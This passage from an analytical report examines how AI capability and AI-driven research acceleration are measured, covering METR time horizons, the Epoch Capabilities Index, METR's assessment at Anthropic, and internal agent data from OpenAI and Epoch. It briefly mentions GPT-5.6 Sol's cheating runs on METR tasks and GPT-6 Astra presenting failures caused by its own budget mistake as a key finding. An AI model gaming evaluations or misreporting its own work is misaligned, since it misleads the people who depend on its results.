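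Their curve predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did. It mainly changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. These are older models such as GPT-4, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for the leading models of 2026. But the problem could recur, because difficulty may not rise steadily over newly added long tasks either. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally difficult, horizons could jump tenfold with very little improvement in the models.

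In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' underlying abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore represent ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

The labels also depend on whose times were used. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in November 2026, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, would then range from 2.3 to 12.3 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

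The doubling time should be more robust. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours should be 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still double the last. But an error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

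Engineers can differ in speed by much more than a factor of 2.3. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's staff were about ten times as fast as the outside engineers it hired. The same task could count as one hour or ten, depending on whether the person already knew the code.

Sampling error is largest for the best models, because they fail so few of the tasks. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Scoring decisions, such as how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, can add more uncertainty.

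Time horizons may also not work at all outside software. They work only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which this relationship was weak. One was METR's own attempt to apply the method to understanding videos, and the other covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A research task may take people a month because the experiments are slow or because nobody knows what to try, and there is little reason to expect these two kinds of task to be equally hard for an agent.

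### Does one unit always mean the same improvement?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. On a scale with equal intervals, such as degrees Celsius for temperature, a one-unit increase is the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. Claims that AI progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require this property.

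The distances between models on the ECI depend on an assumed sigmoid relation between capability and benchmark score. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark goes from 12% to 88%, and its successor reaches 98%. Under a sigmoid with a slope of 1, these gains are 4.0 and 1.9 units of capability, so the first is about twice as large as the second. If the relation is a straight line instead, the gains are 76 and 10 points, and the first is more than seven times as large. The data give little basis for choosing between such curves. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the share of variation explained by the fit went from 0.864 to 0.868.

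Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis compares this to asking whether an IQ gain from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. The scale makes the two gains equal by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Time horizons have a real zero and a natural unit, but treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to strange conclusions. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons has as much to do with people as with AI, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task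 gets harder. A mathematics student may take a thousand times as long over a hard problem as over an easy one, but no one would say the hard problem takes a thousand times the ability.

Lewis also questions whether the ECI and time horizons are independent evidence of the acceleration that both show in 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived at about that time, and so did many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. If designers build tests around what the newest models do best, a single scale gives that skill more weight, and progress seems to speed up. METR's suite has a similar join between very short tasks and longer ones, with at least one odd effect. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.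 Lewis considers the benchmark-design explanation for 2024 far from conclusive.

The best reply is that many uses of these scales don't need equal intervals. Lewis accepts that the order of models is roughly right, and order is enough to decide which model to use or which to test first for dangerous abilities. The broad shape of the ECI trend doesn't depend much on the curve either, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

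Predictions about observable results also don't depend on how the index is scaled. If someone stretched the top half of the index and squeezed the bottom half, every model would get a new number, but each model's expected score on each benchmark could stay the same. Ho and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind by using the index to predict models' time horizons, which are measured on a different set of tests. They used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to work out how capability translates into horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Their prediction explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with 75% for a prediction from GPQA Diamond, a single test of graduate-level science.

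Forecasts are a harder case, because extending a straight line gives different dates on different scales. Past data can at least show which scale has produced a straight line so far. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January 2026 forecast that used the trend in the logarithm of time horizons to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. An extrapolation of the ECI from September 2024 would also have been slightly too low over the following year. Both forecasts were still much more useful than no forecast, and neither required a scale with equal intervals.

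Lewis's objection applies most strongly to claims about acceleration, because they compare the size of gains at different times. One such claim is the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured on a benchmark index of Anthropic's models, described in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Such findings can also be false positives. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Apparent acceleration is a reason to look for other evidence, preferably in units that matter for their own sake. Lewis suggests money as the least bad candidate, and METR's expenditure horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun uses that unit.

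### Could one scale cover tests of AI research?

An index of research ability would be very useful, since the results in earlier sections range from 0% to 86% for the same model. But the method needs models that have been tested on more than one benchmark, and research benchmarks have few in common. The strongest models tested on AIRS-Bench, ResearchGym and REE are all different. MLS-Bench and NatureBench share at least Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which is enough to start linking those two benchmarks, but none of these models links them to REE.

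Claude Opus 5.5, the only model scored on both benchmarks, gets 86% on REE and 58% on FrontierCS 2. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, FrontierCS 2 would be about 1.5 units harder than REE. One shared model is not enough to tell whether the slopes are even roughly equal.

Scores close to 0% or 100% are almost no help in placing a model on a common scale. No model reached the high-performance level on any FrontierML challenge, and none of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed all the checks. A model that scores 0% could be just below the difficulty of a steep benchmark or far below that of a shallow one. Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks before it calculates a model's index for a particular field, and many research tests would currently fail that rule. Partial scores, such as the share of criteria a paper meets, would provide more information.

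Budgets are a further problem, because the formula gives each model a single capability value regardless of budget. On the NanoGPT optimizer track, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after one day and 81.7% by the end of its run. With a slope of 1, these scores correspond to capabilities 1.9 units apart, nearly the distance between Model 1 and Model 2 in the example. In an index that mixed one-day runs with week-long ones, a longer run could easily look like higher capability. Evaluators could estimate capability separately for each combination of model, scaffold and budget, but the benchmarks would have even fewer combinations in common than they have models.

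The most serious difficulty is the mix of tasks. Verifiable tasks are easy to score, so they far outnumber tests of judgement and would dominate any index. A scale with one ability can explain why Opus 5.5 did so well on REE and so badly on *Into the Unknown* only by giving *Into the Unknown* a very high difficulty. It would then predict that models will start to pass *Into the Unknown* once they become good enough at optimisation. If judgement is a separate skill, that prediction could be badly wrong even if the scale fits all the optimisation benchmarks well. METR's judgement tasks are too few to show whether it is separate. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so optimisation and judgement may well improve at different speeds.

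Converting from one scale to another makes such mistakes larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the popular forecasts are far too optimistic. A more cautious reading is that the two kinds of horizon describe different tasks, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and work inside a company often has neither. The benchmark horizons could then be accurate for benchmarks but useless for predicting how long a research project an agent can finish.

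A small coordinated experiment would help more than better statistics. If evaluators ran the same four or five models, including some older ones, on several research benchmarks with one scaffold and one budget, they could estimate the slopes and see whether a single ability fits the scores. At least two of the benchmarks should test judgement and give partial scores, so that evaluators could fit judgement separately and compare the two orderings of the models.

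## What data from inside AI companies adds

AI companies can see how agents perform on work that somebody needs, such as diagnosing a crashed training run that is holding up a researcher's project. Benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a program can score. If models that score well on benchmarks also handle researchers' requests well, benchmark results carry over to real research.

The same data make it hard to separate the agent's work from people's work. The researcher noticed the crash, wrote the request and judged the answer, but the company may record the whole episode as one task that an agent completed. Progress across a whole company is even harder to attribute, because a company can speed up through better agents, more staff, more processors or an idea that somebody had without AI.

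### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and interviewed staff about fifteen times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that its staff saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and benchmark scores for internal models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so it relied heavily on data that Anthropic supplied (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

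METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

METR concluded that after October 2025, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who replotted the graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

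| Analysis | Current pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |

The confidence interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis, but the choice of analysis matters about as much. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would probably make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. All these estimates also assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which Lewis disputes.

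Including the unreleased models changes the trend a lot. Their scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue this from the public models alone. But dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. For example, a one-off gain of 4 points plus a year of progress at 25 points gives the same total as a year at 29 points with no jump. The two descriptions give different forecasts because a company can't count on another jump next year.

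### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

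Outsiders can't check this attribution because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic withheld most of METR's most informative evidence, including these reasons, and said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the question.

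Attributing the speed-up to AI matters because Anthropic's safety threshold is met only if the pace doubles and AI is the plausible cause. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

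METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has now crossed it. Because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so the decision to treat the threshold as crossed requires judgement.

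### Why a faster trend doesn't show what agents do alone

The index would rise equally fast at two companies that had both doubled their pace, even if they relied on AI in different ways. At the first, agents might carry out whole projects while people mainly read the results. At the second, agents might be unable to finish a project but write code and fix crashes so quickly that each researcher could test many more ideas. If all the researchers left, the first company would hardly slow down, while research at the second would stop. Anthropic seems closer to the second, since METR found that AI working entirely alone was not yet producing major advances on the parts of training that matter most.

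Counting decisions doesn't distinguish the two cases either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that humans are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But if people make five of every hundred decisions, and one of those is which of two training methods to pursue for the next three months, those five could matter more than the other 95.

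The trend is better evidence of uplift. Cotra had estimated that doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work four to nine times faster. Sustaining that pace would require a larger speedup, perhaps tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times faster, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match.

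That agreement is weaker than it looks, because people are bad at estimating their own uplift. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The twelvefold figure comes from informal reports, which are unlikely to be more reliable than the survey.

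Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Yet the model scores 166 on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic may have stronger unreleased models, use its agents more heavily, or measure acceleration differently. In any of these cases, a model's benchmark scores would be a poor guide to how much it speeds up the company that built it.

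### Success rates on OpenAI's internal tasks

OpenAI's figures from 18 November come closer to measuring standalone work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

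Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, the average depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds of task, changing the mix from 40 checks and 60 inference tasks to 60 checks and 40 inference tasks would raise the agents' overall success rate from about 47% to 57%, even though the agents were no better at either kind.

Researchers' choices about which tasks to give agents could bias the success rate in either direction. They may keep tasks they think agents can't do, which raises the rate. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which hides progress. The second effect is likely at OpenAI, because it reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Giving each new model the same sample of past tasks would remove this problem.

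OpenAI also defines success differently from a benchmark, counting a task as successful if the AI completes it without anyone stepping in. A task the AI would probably have completed may therefore count as a failure because a researcher stepped in to save ten minutes, while a flawed answer may count as a success because the researcher accepted it. The researcher has also already decided the task is worth doing. OpenAI wrote in its September report that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

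OpenAI also publishes other measures, which it divides into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and OpenAI's own capability index. More code and experiments needn't mean more discoveries, and OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-5.6 Sol that its usage figures don't directly measure research progress. They do show how much its researchers can spend, with Udinmwen reporting that some use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. That is more than twice what METR let each speedrun agent spend in five days. Agents inside the company may therefore achieve things that outside tests with smaller budgets miss.

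### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam's factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google apply at 80% success to models with the same index scores. The Google figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also infers a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

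The factors of 33 and 41 are fairer comparisons than the larger ratios, which compare the companies' results with a stronger model. If Naam used the same internal figures for both comparisons, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

Much of the gap depends on using an 80% success threshold. Agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes, yet they finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If both figures describe similar models, a logistic curve through them reaches 50% at about two hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon. In the earlier METR example, the 50% horizon was only five times the 80% one (64 minutes against 13). With that ratio, the matched benchmark horizon at 50% would be about 33 hours, and the gap would be about 15-fold, less than half of Naam's figure for OpenAI.

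Such a flat curve could arise if some internal tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the request is unclear or the experiment can't work. Naam's post responds to critics who raise this problem. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible for the model with the 64-minute horizon. It then has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls from 13 minutes to under three. Its 50% horizon falls much less, from 64 minutes to about 42. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the model could not exceed 80% even on the shortest ones. METR's tasks are different because test designers can check that each one has a solution.

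The hours may not be comparable either. METR mostly times engineers who are new to the code, and its own staff were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from METR's codebase. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task there might take an outside engineer two hours. That difference alone could reduce a factor of 33 to about three. The benchmark horizons are also uncertain, because Naam inferred them from index scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks.

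The comparison suggests that a seven-hour benchmark horizon isn't enough reason to trust an agent with seven hours of company research. Unclear requests are a normal part of research, so an agent that can't handle them lacks a useful skill. The comparison doesn't show that METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 33.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If OpenAI's hours are always ten times as demanding as METR's, the ratio is wrong but the growth rate is still right. However, a shift towards harder or less clearly described tasks could slow the measured growth, and four months is a short time to judge a trend.

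### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Luna training run

Success rates don't show what an agent did on a particular task, which matters a great deal in the best-known case from inside OpenAI. The company said in mid-2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself. A researcher had given Sol what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt", asking it to find the right training configurations, pick suitable processors, start the training script and check that everything was running correctly.

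The Decoder later added a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, who said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol's task was to adapt it to Luna and run the job, which is a smaller role than designing another AI system. Liu estimated that this work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

If nobody intervened after the prompt, this was a useful standalone run. Two weeks of work by two people is about 160 hours, far more than METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol's time horizon. But OpenAI announced a single success and did not say how many similar jobs had failed. Some of the 160 hours may also have been spent waiting for training runs, which takes little skill.

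When Sol had to invent a post-training method for Epoch AI's InnovationEval, it achieved only 15% of the target paper's gain after corrections. The two results suggest that Sol was much better at carrying out a known procedure than at improving on it, although OpenAI's infrastructure and staff knowledge may also have made the Luna job easier. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal benchmark of research tasks, but the score is an average over debugging, optimisation and experiments, so it can't show which of these abilities improved.

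### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work. It gives every model the same tasks and grades the output by the standard it applies to employees, which avoids the main problems with OpenAI's data. The tasks include planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 of these tasks in October, and that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

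The 65% is the average share of grading criteria that the work met. It isn't a success rate, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The criteria may differ in difficulty. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, a single mistake spoiled otherwise competent work. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who knew the project might have fixed the budget in a minute, but someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it. If an employee had corrected the same mistake at a company, the company's data might have recorded a productive day with AI.

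The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met Epoch's employee standard. High benchmark scores again did not fully carry over to ordinary work, this time with tasks and graders independent of the models' developers.

However, Epoch's choice of tasks makes complete success less likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will be those that still need people, and the average score may hardly rise even as agents take over more of the work. Counting the tasks Epoch has handed over would measure that progress better. The test also has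 only 11 tasks, all from one small research institute, which is too narrow a sample to predict what agents can do at an AI company, where more of the work is code.
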